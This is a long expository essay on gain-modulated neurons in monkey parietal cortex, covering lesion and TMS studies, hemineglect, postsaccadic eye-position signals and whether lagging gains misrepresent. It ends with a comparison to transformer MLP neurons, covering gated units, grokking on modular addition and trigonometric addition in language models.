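Li and Andersen (2001) then used a task in which the monkey had to account for an eye movement. A target flashed while the monkey looked at a fixation light. The monkey made a 10° horizontal saccade to a second light, waited there, and then looked in darkness to where the target had been. The first saccade could end 5° left of straight ahead, for example, after either a rightward movement from 15° left or a leftward movement from 5° right. The direction of the first saccade should matter if the brain relies on a signal from LIP about how the eyes have just moved, and the end point should matter if it relies on an eye-position signal.

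Across ten injections in two monkeys, the second saccade started later and failed more often when the first had ended on the side opposite the injection. With the end point held constant, the direction of the first saccade had much less effect. When the monkeys made only one saccade, the impairment did not vary significantly with eye position.

So the brain seems to use LIP's eye-position information when a task requires it and to do without it otherwise. This is good evidence that some later stage uses the information, as both the conjunction view and the population view require. It doesn't favour either view, because muscimol silences every neuron it reaches, including any that signal only eye position. The result is also compatible with the no-representation view, since removing a relay would also disrupt whatever depends on it.

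Magnetic pulses through the skull can briefly disturb the human cortex. Van Koningsbruggen, Gabay and colleagues (2010) describe a study by van Donkelaar and Müri in which pulses over the right parietal cortex made the second of two saccades less accurate, but only if the first went left and the second right. If the first saccade always starts from the same position, its direction and end point vary together, so a result like this can't show which of them matters. Li and Andersen's task avoided this problem by starting the first saccade from several positions.

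In *Specificity of human parietal saccade and reach regions during transcranial magnetic stimulation*, pulses over a region near the border with the occipital lobe pulled reaches towards the point of gaze and left saccades unchanged. In the sum a = r + e, weakening the retinal term r would produce this error, because the reach would then fall between the line of sight and the target. Weakening the eye-position term e would instead pull the reach towards where a target at the same retinal position would be if the eyes pointed straight ahead. The result suggests that the region serves reaching, which is consistent with all three views.

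### Hemineglect

After damage to the right parietal cortex, some patients stop responding to things on their left, a condition called hemineglect. This left side could be defined relative to the line of sight or the trunk, and an object can be to the left of one and to the right of the other.

Pouget and Sejnowski describe an experiment by Karnath and colleagues in which patients identified a stimulus on either side of a fixation point, with the head either straight or turned 15° to the right relative to the trunk (Pouget and Sejnowski's first account of the experiment gives 20°). The stimuli moved with the head, so their retinal positions stayed the same, but the left stimulus now occupied the position relative to the trunk that the right one had occupied when the head was straight. Turning the head should have had no effect if the deficit were purely retinal, whereas patients should have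 done as well with the left stimulus as they had with the right one when the head was straight if the deficit were purely trunk-centred. Their performance with the left stimulus improved, but did not reach that level.

Pouget and Sejnowski reproduced this by removing units from their model. They gave each hemisphere more units for the opposite side, in both retinal position and posture, and then deleted the right hemisphere's units. The remaining units responded more strongly the further right the stimulus was on the retina, and the further right the eyes or head pointed. A simple formula captures the effect:

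strength = 100 + 2r + h

Here r is the retinal position and h is the angle of the head on the trunk. With stimuli at −7.5° and 7.5° on the retina, it gives these values.

| | Left stimulus | Right stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Head straight | 85 | 115 |
| Head 15° right | 100 | 130 |

Turning the head raises the left stimulus's value from 85 to 100, still short of 115, which matches the pattern in the patients. But the formula is a plain sum, so separate retinal and head-position signals could produce the same pattern without any multiplication. The balance of the two frames depends on how steep the gradients are. The deficit would be purely retinal if the coefficient of h were 0 and purely trunk-centred if it were 2. Pouget and Sejnowski acknowledge that recordings support the retinal gradient but that the posture gradient had yet to be shown. Neglect in mixed frames is therefore compatible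 with the basis-function account but doesn't test its central claim, that the units combine signals nonlinearly.

The model also shows why we should be cautious about inferring what a population represents from the reference frame of an error. In an experiment by Arguin and Bub, responses to a target were faster when it was at the right end of a row of distractors than when it was at the left end, even though its retinal position was the same. This looks like neglect of the left side of an object, but the model produces the same effect without any object-centred units. The most active stimulus wins the competition for selection first, so distractors to the right of the target delay its selection. When the model has to cross out lines spread over a page, it misses almost all of those on the left half, even though the loss of units is gradual. This happens because lines on the right recover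 after selection and win again before those on the far left are selected.

Other explanations of neglect rely on competition from the start. Deco and Rolls (2002) extend a model of attention in which stimuli on the neglected side attract attention only weakly. Heinke and Humphreys, in *Attention, spatial representation and visual neglect*, simulate objects competing for recognition. Andersen and Buneo also note a debate about whether neglect comes from parietal damage or from damage to the nearby superior temporal gyrus.

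Experiments on monkeys avoid the uncertainty about the lesion site. According to *Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area and Oculomotor Behaviors*, silencing LIP produced extinction, a failure to respond to a stimulus on the affected side when another competes with it. When the experimenter varied the monkeys' fixation position, a head-centred frame described the extinction best. This links a head-centred deficit to an area with gain fields, but the deficit does not quite match the mixture of reference frames that the lesioned model predicts. None of these findings distinguishes between the three views, because removing units should bias behaviour whatever the units represent.

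### Learning at one gaze angle

People wearing prisms that shift their view learn to reach accurately in fewer than 20 trials. Pouget and Sejnowski cite a study by Ghahramani, Wolpert and Jordan of how learning at one location spreads to others. The study suggested that people learn in terms of positions in space, not joint angles, but could not identify the reference frame. Pouget and Sejnowski predict that changing gaze direction should alter how the learning spreads, even if the target stays in the same place relative to the body.

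We can work out the size of the effect in their 121-unit model. Suppose a readout learns by the delta rule to correct its error for a lamp straight ahead with the eyes straight ahead, and has no practice at any other combination. The share of the correction that carries over to another combination is then

Σ hᵢ(trained) × hᵢ(tested) / Σ hᵢ(trained)²

where each sum runs over all the units. The last column of the table adds a second set of units whose gain falls as the eyes turn right, as in the lesioned model.

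| Tested combination | Rising gains only | Rising and falling gains |
|---|---|---|
| Same retinal position, eyes 16° right | 115% | 93% |
| Same retinal position, eyes 16° left | 71% | 93% |
| Same head-centred position, eyes 16° right | 95% | 77% |
| Same head-centred position, eyes 16° left | 59% | 77% |

The correction would carry over fully in the first two rows if people learned only through eye-centred cells, and in the last two if they learned only through head-centred cells. The model matches neither case. But with both kinds of gain, a 16° change of gaze reduces the correction that carries over by only 7% when the retinal position stays the same, so an experiment would need precise measurements to detect the reduction.

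A perceptual study by Mayhew offers some support for an effect of gaze. People looked back and forth between a clockwise spiral on their right and an anticlockwise one on their left. When the spirals stopped, each appeared to turn the opposite way. People looked directly at both spirals, so the same part of the retina received both motions. If the after-effects depended only on retinal position, they should have cancelled.

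Gain-modulated units can explain this, but people could also use gaze direction as a cue to which of two learned responses applies. For reaching, learning in separate eye-centred and head-centred areas could produce a mixed pattern like the one in the table. How far learning spreads to other eye positions depends mainly on how broadly the units respond. With the narrow single-angle units of the nine-case example, it would not spread at all. That result would fit the conjunction view, since each correction would belong to one combination, but the broad spread in the table fits all three views.

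### Changing the gain of identified cells

A more decisive experiment would alter the gain of cells with known tuning and measure the errors in both saccades and reaches. The experimenters would first map each cell's receptive field and gain field. They would then raise the visual response of a group of similar cells by, say, 20%, perhaps with light-sensitive proteins, while leaving the background activity and the retinal peak unchanged. They would do this on a few randomly chosen trials, to give the monkey little chance to adapt.

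The step-gain units from earlier show what a weighted sum predicts. For a lamp 10° to the left of the line of sight, this readout gives the head-centred position in degrees:

a = −20u(−10, −10) + 10u(−10, 0) + 10u(−10, 10)

Raising the first unit's activity by 20% makes the reach land 4° too far left at every eye position. Raising the second unit's activity makes the reach land 2° too far right when the eyes are at 0° or 10° and has no effect when they are at −10°. A saccade needs only the retinal position, which a readout can obtain as −10u(−10, −10). Raising the first unit's activity therefore makes the saccade land 2° too far left, and raising the second unit's activity has no effect on it.

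On the conjunction view, the second unit's firing represents that the lamp is 10° left of the line of sight and that the eyes are straight ahead or further right. If the lamp and eyes are already in those positions, stronger firing should make the monkey respond faster or more reliably rather than miss. Any errors should pull both the eyes and the hand towards the combinations that the cells prefer. Errors that instead follow the cells' weights, and differ between the eyes and the hand, would be strong evidence against the view that later stages use each cell's conjunction. They would not settle whether the population represents anything, because the no-representation view also predicts them.

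If neither movement changed, that would be evidence against a fixed weighted sum that relied heavily on the altered cells. Other cells might be compensating, or later neurons might be comparing the cells with one another, as in the earlier calculation of retinal position from the ratio of two units' activity. Raising both units' activity by 20% leaves that ratio unchanged. The experimenters could test for such a comparison by raising the gain of only one of two groups of cells with neighbouring receptive fields.

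## What happens when the eye-position signal is wrong

A saccade may naturally do part of what that experiment would do deliberately. For a short time after the eyes land, many gain-modulated cells seem to respond as if the eyes were still in their old position. This gives us another way to compare the three views, because a signal can be false only if it represents something rather than merely causing a response.

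Sun and Goldberg (2016), in *Corollary Discharge and Oculomotor Proprioception*, trace two accounts of how the brain could keep track of eye movements to Hermann von Helmholtz and Charles Sherrington. Helmholtz proposed that the brain uses a copy of the command that moves the eyes, now called a corollary discharge. Sherrington proposed that it measures where the eyes are. The copy can be available before the eyes move, but the brain can measure their new position only afterwards.

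### Probes flashed after a saccade

Xu, Karachi and Goldberg (2012), in *The postsaccadic unreliability of gain fields*, studied 89 LIP neurons with gain fields. They compared each neuron's responses during steady fixation with its response to a probe flashed in its receptive field soon after a saccade, at delays of 50 milliseconds or more. If the gain already reflected the new eye position, the neuron should have responded to the probe as it did during steady fixation at that position.

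Just after a saccade, none of the neurons responded as their steady gain fields predicted for the new eye position. Most responded as they would have at the old position, and the rest matched neither prediction. The gain remained unreliable for at least 150 milliseconds after the saccade, yet the monkeys' eye movements were accurate. Xu and colleagues conclude that the motor system can't be using a simple gain-field calculation to locate a target that appears so soon after a saccade.

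They measured the lag with an index, which Stocks and Hamker also apply to their model:

index = (response to probe − steady response at new position) / (steady response at old position − steady response at new position)

Suppose a neuron fires 40 impulses a second when the eyes point left and 20 when they point right. After a saccade from left to right, a response of 40 gives an index of 1, meaning the gain hasn't changed, and a response of 20 gives 0. A response of 50 gives 1.5, which matches neither position nor any between them.

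The step-gain units show how a weighted sum would change if the gains still reflected the previous eye position. The lamp is 10° left of the line of sight, and the eyes have just moved from 10° left to 10° right, so the lamp is now straight ahead of the head. The last column uses the same head-centred readout as before, −20u(−10, −10) + 10u(−10, 0) + 10u(−10, 10).

| Gains after the saccade | u(−10, −10) | u(−10, 0) | u(−10, 10) | Head-centred readout |
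|---|---|---|---|---|
| All old | 1 | 0 | 0 | −20° |
| Only the second unit updated | 1 | 1 | 0 | −10° |
| Only the third unit updated | 1 | 0 | 1 | −10° |
| All updated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0° |

If all the gains still reflected the old eye position, a reach would miss by 20°, the size of the saccade. But the readout for a saccade to the lamp, −10u(−10, −10), gives the correct −10° in every row. Accurate saccades are therefore evidence against old gains only if the task requires eye position, for instance because the eyes move again between the flash and the response.

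The brain could also wait for the gains to update before reading out the flash's position. Monkeys in a related experiment took 215 milliseconds on average to begin a saccade to a visible target, and some gains may have updated by then. If a neuron is still firing for the remembered flash when its gain updates, and the update rescales that firing, a late readout could be accurate even though the first response was wrong. LIP neurons have gain fields for remembered targets, so this is possible, but the earliest part of the response would still be unusable.

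### Eye position from many neurons

Earlier in 2012, Morris, Kubischik and colleagues had reported a much faster signal in *Dynamics of Eye-Position Signals in the Dorsal Visual System*. They recorded 290 neurons from LIP, VIP and the motion areas MT and MST in two monkeys. The monkeys made 10° saccades to the right or downwards in near darkness. No probe flashed after the saccade, so the recordings show how the neurons' ongoing firing changed.

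For each saccade, Morris and colleagues split the neurons into those whose firing ended up higher and those whose firing ended up lower, then subtracted the second group's average from the first's. The difference began to change less than 100 milliseconds before the eyes moved, but reached its new value only 10 to 150 milliseconds after they stopped. They call this a brief "misrepresentation of eye position".

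Their results for LIP were less consistent. In a second experiment, with 40° saccades, the signal from 24 LIP neurons didn't begin to update until after the saccade. They suggest that saccade-related bursts of firing may have masked an earlier change. The sample is small, but LIP is where Xu and colleagues found gains that still reflected the old eye position.

Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg (2013) defend these signals more generally in *Eye-Position Signals in the Dorsal Visual System Are Accurate and Precise on Short Timescales*. However, they later wrote that the accuracy they found in LIP was for periods of fixation. A signal can be accurate during a short fixation but wrong just after a saccade.

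*Inferring eye position from populations of lateral intraparietal neurons*, by Graf and Andersen (2014), is the most direct reply to the 89-neuron study. They recorded 343 LIP neurons in 51 groups, with all the neurons in a group recorded at once, while two monkeys made saccades to remembered targets in darkness. Nine starting positions and eight directions gave 25 possible end positions, 8° apart. A statistical decoder calculated the probability of every position or direction from the number of impulses each neuron fired.

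The decoder could identify the old position, the saccade's direction and the new position before, during and after the saccade. It identified the new position better than chance even before the target appeared. Knowing the starting position would help with this, because it leaves only eight of the 25 end positions possible. Accuracy for the new position rose sharply when the target appeared and again around the saccade. Twenty neurons chosen for their usefulness did nearly as well as many more. The actual groups of about seven neurons each did significantly worse, but their accuracy followed a similar time course. Graf and Andersen conclude that gain fields update "almost instantly".

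Morris, Bremmer and Krekelberg (2016), in *The Dorsal Visual System Predicts Future and Remembers Past Eye Position*, reanalysed 276 of their neurons with a linear readout. They chose the weights using half the trials and tested them on the other half. Single neurons didn't reliably follow past, present or future eye position, but a weighted sum of them could follow the present position closely. Other weights on the same neurons gave a signal that changed about 100 milliseconds before the saccade, or up to about 200 milliseconds after it.

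This shows that a later neuron with fixed weights could obtain a fast signal, but it isn't quite a test of eye position in the head. The researchers averaged each neuron's firing over five starting positions, and the readout only had to reproduce how far the eyes had moved right or down. Activity related to the saccade itself could provide much of that. Stocks and Hamker also point out that the monkeys looked at the target as soon as it appeared, so some activity before the saccade could have been a response to the target.

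### Where the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different measurements.

| Study | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Single LIP neurons' responses to flashed probes | Old or unpredictable gain for at least 150 ms after the saccade |
| Morris and colleagues, 2012 | Average ongoing firing in four areas | Change begins before the saccade and ends 10–150 ms after it |
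| Graf and Andersen | Ongoing firing of groups of LIP neurons | Old and new positions available throughout |
| Morris and colleagues, 2016 | Weighted sums of ongoing firing in four areas | Past, present and future signals available together |

Only the first row concerns the gain of a visual response to a flash. The 1990 recordings showed that a neuron's firing rate before a target appears can depend on eye position even when its added response to the target does not. Fast changes in ongoing firing therefore don't show that visual gain changes quickly too, and Graf and Andersen go beyond their measurements when they say that gain fields update almost instantly.

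A population can also carry information about the new eye position when none of its neurons signals that position. If some neurons still signal the old position, −10°, and others signal a saccade of 20° to the right, a readout can add the two to get the new position, 10°. This calculation needs the old signal. Graf and Andersen describe the new position as a combination of the old one and the saccade's direction.

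Stocks and Hamker built a model of LIP that works much this way. One set of its neurons receives a measured eye-position signal that arrives 120 to 250 milliseconds late. Another receives a corollary discharge that builds up from 50 milliseconds before the saccade and then fades. The first set reproduces the old gains, while a linear readout of both sets tracks eye position accurately. A brief corollary discharge would also make neurons respond in ways that no steady gain field could predict, as some of the recorded neurons did. The model shows that the two findings are compatible, though Stocks and Hamker chose the late signal to match the first finding.

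Two conflicts remain. Graf and Andersen found no drop in accuracy around the saccade, whereas the 2012 study by Morris and colleagues found that the eye-position signal was wrong at that time. Part of the difference may be that Graf and Andersen's decoder chose between positions 8° apart, while the signal in the 2012 study varied continuously, so a small lag could show up only in the 2012 study. The second conflict is over how general the slow gain is. *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion* reports that visual responses in MST reflect the new eye position almost as soon as the eyes arrive. These visual responses suggest that slow gains are not a feature of the whole visual system, but they don't contradict the finding for LIP.

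### Receptive fields that move before the eyes

A brain can update a remembered location without knowing eye position. Suppose a lamp flashes 25° to the right of the line of sight, and a saccade then moves the eyes 20° to the right. The lamp's remembered location is now 25 − 20 = 5° to the right of the new line of sight. This calculation, called remapping, needs only the lamp's original retinal position and the size and direction of the saccade.

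Duhamel, Colby and Goldberg (1992) found activity in parietal cortex that fits prediction, and Grush takes their experiment as evidence of it. In the lamp example, the receptive fields of some neurons would shift from 5° to 25° to the right before the eyes moved. Nearly all the neurons responded when a saccade brought the location of a flash that had already ended into their receptive field.

Remapping could explain how monkeys made accurate eye movements while their gains were wrong, but its errors add up. If each subtraction has an independent error, the variance after six saccades should be three times the variance after two. Semework and colleagues cite a study in which people's saccades to a remembered target were about as inaccurate after six intervening saccades as after two. In another, variability grew steadily over the first few saccades and more slowly after that. The second group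 proposed that people begin with remapping and then switch to a memory that doesn't depend on where the eyes point. Gain fields could supply that memory, since by then they would have had time to update.

This division of labour also fits Li and Andersen's evidence that monkeys use eye-position information from LIP, because the monkeys in that study waited between the two saccades. If they had made the second saccade within 100 milliseconds of the first, the direction of the first saccade might have mattered more.

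Some evidence of such a memory comes from LIP itself. In *A spatial memory signal* (Semework, Steenrod and Goldberg, 2018), monkeys repeatedly saw a probe that was irrelevant to their task, then made a saccade that brought the probe's location into a neuron's receptive field. Of 72 neurons, 33 came to respond after the same saccade on trials without a probe. This response was weaker and later than the response to a visible probe, and it faded over further trials without the probe.

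To rule out the possibility that these neurons had simply learned to associate the saccade with a visual response, Semework and colleagues tested 44 neurons with a probe that never entered the receptive field. Whenever the probe appeared, the monkey had to make a different saccade, which moved the receptive field elsewhere. On trials without the probe, the original saccade brought the probe's now-empty location into the receptive field, and the neurons as a group still responded.

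So LIP neurons can receive information about a remembered place without having responded to a stimulus there. The task alone doesn't show that the memory is head-centred. The monkey could have remembered the probe's position relative to the fixation point, and because the head was fixed, a memory in room coordinates would give the same result. The memory also seems to come from outside the recorded neurons, so its effects in LIP don't show that gain-modulated units there store it.

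### Errors people make

People misjudge the position of flashes that appear around the time of a saccade. In darkness, they typically see a flash just before a saccade as displaced in the direction of the saccade, and one just after it as displaced in the opposite direction. The 2012 study by Morris and colleagues showed that adding their neural eye-position signal to the flash's true retinal position gives errors of this kind, peaking at about half the size of the saccade.

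The gains in LIP predict different errors. Suppose the eyes are straight ahead and about to move 10° to the right when a light flashes at the centre of the retina. The visual signal takes about 66 milliseconds to reach the cortex, and by then the eyes have moved. If the eye-position signal is halfway to its new value, adding retinal position and eye position gives 0 + 5 = 5°, an error in the direction of the saccade. If the gain still reflects the old position, the sum is 0 + 0 = 0°, which is correct. For a flash just after the eyes land, the old gain would put the light 10° too far left. People misplace the earlier flash, so they must rely at least partly on something other than the old gains.

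The match with the neural signal is suggestive, but Morris and colleagues had to choose the delay between the flash and when the brain combines it with the eye-position signal. The best delay was 66 milliseconds for one set of human results. For another it was negative, which would mean combining the flash with an eye-position signal from before the flash, though they report good fits over a wide range of delays. They also compared monkeys' neurons with people's judgements, and did not measure where their own monkeys saw anything.

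Faulty remapping could cause such errors too. *A circuit model for transsaccadic space updating and mislocalization* (Wang, Tsien and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which shifting receptive fields keep lasting objects in the right place but misplace brief flashes. In the model, a flash closer to the saccade produces a smaller shift by the time the eyes have moved. If this explanation is correct, people's errors are weak evidence about gain fields.

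### Is an old gain false?

The conjunction view gives the clearest answer when a unit keeps firing after a saccade moves the eyes out of its preferred range. The content of u(−10, 0) would include the eyes being straight ahead or further right, so its firing is false once the eyes are 10° left. After a saccade back into that range, the unit stays silent when it should fire. That looks more like a failure to represent something than a false representation, as with a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire rather than one that goes off without a fire.

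We could avoid calling either case an error by changing what we take the unit to represent. Perhaps it represents where the eyes were 150 milliseconds ago, which would make the same firing accurate. There is some reason to do this. A typical fixation lasts about 300 milliseconds, so if the unit represents current eye position, a gain that stays out of date for 150 milliseconds after each eye movement would be wrong for half of the monkey's fixation time. A theory that ties content to normal conditions could hardly treat that as a rare malfunction. But we can't tell from the firing alone whether the unit represents past eye position accurately or current eye position inaccurately.

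On the population view, the answer depends on which readout matters. When all the gains in the table are old, the pattern is the one that would normally occur with the lamp 20° left of the head, so a head-centred readout is wrong while the retinal readout is still correct. When only the third unit has updated, the pattern doesn't normally occur at any eye position. The readout still produces −10°, but it is hard to say that the pattern represents −10° unless some later stage uses the readout's weights.

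If a readout combines old eye position with a saccade signal, as in the model by Stocks and Hamker, the population represents the present eye position correctly, but on the conjunction view most of its units are individually false. That view then implies a large number of errors that have no effect on anything the animal does. It seems simpler to say, with the population view, that the units contribute to a correct representation and have no false contents of their own.

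The no-representation view can explain the same facts without giving the population any content either. In the kite example, suppose the string's angle has just risen from 0.3 to 0.5 radians. If a calculator uses the old angle in the cubic term and the new one elsewhere, that term is −0.45 metres instead of −2.08, and the calculated height is about 1.6 metres too great. The height is wrong, but we don't have to say that the cubic term misrepresents the kite. An outdated gain may make a head-centred position wrong in the same way.

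Accurate behaviour weakens the case for misrepresentation but doesn't refute it. If a fuel gauge rises slowly after a driver fills the tank, its reading is false for the first minute, even if she knows to ignore it. The needle still represents the fuel level during that minute because she relies on it at other times. Similarly, if later stages use a unit's gain during most of a fixation, the gain could misrepresent eye position just after a saccade, even though nothing is using it then. But an adding machine whose wheels are still turning doesn't give a false total, because it hasn't finished. If later stages never use the gain until it has settled, it is more like the adding machine than the fuel gauge.

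The old signal may also have another use. *Eye position effects on the remapped memory trace of visual motion* reports that Xu and colleagues suggest gain fields could provide feedback to correct the corollary discharge after a movement. A slow signal might be good enough for that purpose, and its slowness wouldn't be an error until the comparison took place.

To test whether the old gain affects behaviour, an experimenter could flash a target 50 to 150 milliseconds after a saccade and have the monkey reach to it, while recording many gain-modulated cells at once. The gains should lag more on some trials than on others. If reaches on the trials with more lag land closer to r plus the old eye position, something downstream is using the lagging signal as if it were current. If reaches stay accurate however much the gains lag, those cells are probably not guiding the reach at that moment, and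 there would be no behavioural reason to call their firing false.

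## How neurons in transformer MLPs combine their inputs

A transformer processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each token's list separately. Their hidden units, called MLP neurons, combine signals much as gain-modulated units do.

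### One block, step by step

Let x be the list for one token. Neuron i multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant bᵢ, and passes the total through a nonlinear function σ:

hᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ · x is the weighted sum. One common choice for σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron also has a list of output weights, oᵢ, as long as x. The block scales each neuron's output weights by its activity and adds everything back:

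new x = x + h₁o₁ + h₂o₂ + … + hₙoₙ

The hidden units of the Zipser–Andersen network work the same way, with a sigmoid for σ. They have separate inputs for retinal position and eye position, whereas a signal in x is usually spread over many numbers. The weights wᵢ determine which signals the neuron picks up. If two signals belong to different tokens, an attention layer must bring them into the same list before a neuron can combine them.

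An MLP neuron can act as one of the product units in the nine-case example without multiplying its inputs together. Suppose six numbers in x, each 0 or 1, indicate the three retinal positions and the three eye positions. A neuron with weights of 1 for "retinal position 10°" and "eyes at −10°", and a constant of −1, has an activity of ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 when both conditions hold and 0 in the other eight cases. The match is poorer when the inputs can take values between 0 and 1. If both inputs are 0.6, the neuron's activity is 0.2, while the product of the inputs is 0.36.

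### Gated neurons

In a gated MLP, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the same list and multiplies them, after applying the nonlinear function to one:

hᵢ = σ(gᵢ · x) × (wᵢ · x)

*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tests several choices of σ. In the original gated linear unit, which Dauphin and colleagues introduced for another type of network, σ is a sigmoid, close to the sigmoid gain in Pouget and Sejnowski's model. SwiGLU instead uses Swish(z) = z × sigmoid(z), which is near zero for large negative z and near z for large positive z, so it doesn't level off as z grows. GeGLU uses a curve of similar shape. Unlike a firing rate, a gated neuron's activity can also be strongly negative, because wᵢ · x can be negative.

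Gated neurons are now common in open models. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reports that the dense Qwen3 models use SwiGLU and that the Gemma model it examines uses GeGLU. The Llama family also uses SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026), as does OLMo (*Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, 2025). Designers adopted these neurons because they improved performance, though *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

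### Adding on a clock

The closest parallel to the lamp problem is modular addition, in which totals wrap round as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. We can turn the two numbers into angles u and v, at 30° per hour. The answer depends only on u + v, much as head-centred position depends only on r + e. No weighted sum of separate signals for u and v can produce cos(u + v), for the same reason that separate retinal and eye-position neurons could not produce a head-centred receptive field.

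Consider a neuron that adds a cosine of each angle and applies ReLU:

h = ReLU(cos(u + p) + cos(v + p))

The phase p is fixed for each neuron and differs between neurons. A standard identity turns the sum inside the brackets into a product:

cos(u + p) + cos(v + p) = 2 cos((u − v)/2) × cos((u + v)/2 + p)

The neuron therefore behaves rather like a gain-modulated unit, with a tuning curve for half the sum of the angles and a gain set by half their difference. When the first cosine is negative, the tuning curve also shifts by half a turn. The neuron's activity alone doesn't indicate the sum, because a change in the difference can have the same effect as a change in the sum.

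Many such neurons together can do better. Applying ReLU to a cosine flattens its negative half, and the resulting row of bumps contains a component that varies twice as fast as the original. Doubling (u + v)/2 + p gives u + v + 2p, so this component depends on the total we want. If the phases are evenly spread round the circle and each neuron has an output weight of cos(2p), the other components almost entirely cancel. For N neurons, the weighted sum is approximately

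(2N/3π) × |cos((u − v)/2)| × cos(u + v)

Without the ReLU, the weighted sum would be zero for every pair of inputs.

The table shows the activity of the neuron with p = 0° and the weighted sum over 12 neurons with phases 30° apart.

| Inputs | Total on the clock | cos(u + v) | One neuron | Weighted sum of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.73 | 1.37 |
| 0 and 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.18 |
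| 7 and 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.37 |
| 10 and 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 11 | 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.37 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.37 |

The single neuron responds equally to 1 + 1 and 1 + 11, and it is inactive for both 7 + 7 and 4 + 4. The weighted sum distinguishes the two cases in each pair. But it equals cos(u + v) times a varying factor, which is zero when the inputs are half a turn apart, as 10 and 4 are.

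Gated neurons could avoid this weakness because multiplication is built into them. Since cos(u + v) = cos u × cos v − sin u × sin v, two neurons that simply multiply would be enough. SwiGLU takes four, two for each product. Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z, so a pair of neurons with opposite gate weights and opposite output weights multiplies its two sums exactly. This doesn't show that training produces such pairs.

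### Networks that learned to add

Small transformers can learn a version of this method from examples. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs as training data. The model soon got those pairs right, but it failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is known as grokking.

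Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network turned each number into angles at five main frequencies. At frequency k, a step of 1 turns the angle by k/113 of a full circle. The network scores a candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between the candidate's angle and u + v. It needs several frequencies because one does not separate neighbouring answers well. At frequency 1, a candidate that is off by 1 would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 52, one of the five, the same candidate scores −0.97.

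The output weights combine the 512 neurons along just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, where a direction is one set of weights across all the neurons. Along each direction, a single term in u + v explained 93% to 98% of the variation. Nanda and colleagues found that keeping only these directions halved the network's error measure, while removing them made the network do worse than giving every answer the same probability.

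For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of sines and cosines at one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. These formulas included terms that don't depend on the total, u + v. Keeping only each neuron's terms in u + v reduced the error measure by 77%, so the other terms had apparently been interfering with the answer.

This analysis did not explain how ReLU neurons produced the products. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained this for a related network that added modulo 59 and also had 512 neurons. They fixed its attention to weight the two inputs equally, which left all the nonlinear computation to the MLP. For each neuron's main frequency, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, as in the derivation above.

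Yip and colleagues interpret the sum over neurons as a numerical integral, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, its activity and output phase set the height, and the size of its weights sets the width. The network's sums differed from the true integrals by 3% to 5% on average. Yip and colleagues also derived limits on the error directly from the weights, without running the network on every pair of inputs, but these limits were much looser, at 48% to 70%.

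Their networks also handled inputs nearly half a turn apart. (No pair is exactly half a turn apart, because 59 is odd.) Most neurons also responded, more weakly, at double their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(u − v) × cos(u + v). This term favors the correct answer most where the main term fails and counts against it where the main term is strongest, so the scores become more even. A formula that depends only on the total explained 98% of the variation in the network's final scores, compared with 86% for one that included the factor |cos((u − v)/2)|.

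When Yip and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron in 100 of them. Of those 100, the phase doubling held closely at every main frequency in 78, and the phases were roughly evenly spread in only 54. The integral therefore describes many of these networks well, but not all of them. It also may not explain the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, where attention varied with the inputs and could do some of the multiplying.

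Later work on grokking has mostly examined why the delay occurs and how general it is. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that grokking also appears in networks that aren't transformers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Varma and colleagues' explanation, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one. Training that penalises large weights eventually favours the generalising circuit because it is more efficient. This account correctly predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise if training continued on much less data. Research on how neurons add has meanwhile moved to language models, which learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text.

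### Addition by neurons in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. In all three models, Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe the activity for a number as a helix with a straight-line component and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

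For 36 + 59, the period-10 angles are 216° and 324°. They add up to 540°, which is 180° after subtracting a full turn, the angle for a final digit of 5. The period-100 angles, 129.6° and 212.4°, add up to 342°, the angle for 95. Unlike the modular networks, a language model also has to distinguish 95 from 195, and the straight-line component can help with that.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum with a different first number, then replacing the activity for that number with the helix fitted to the original one. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for restoring the original activity in full and 6.13 for a general-purpose statistical summary with the same number of dimensions. The helix did worse than this summary on three of the five other tasks they tried, including multiplying by 1.5, so it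 probably isn't the only way these models encode numbers.

Much of their other evidence concerns individual neurons in GPT-J, which has 16,384 in each MLP layer. They estimated every neuron's influence on the answer and kept the top 1%, or 4,587 neurons, while holding the others at their average activity. GPT-J could still complete 80% of the prompts. The weighted sums entering these neurons rose and fell with the first number, the second number and the total, at the same periods as the helix. Formulas based on these patterns performed about 75% as well as the real sums.

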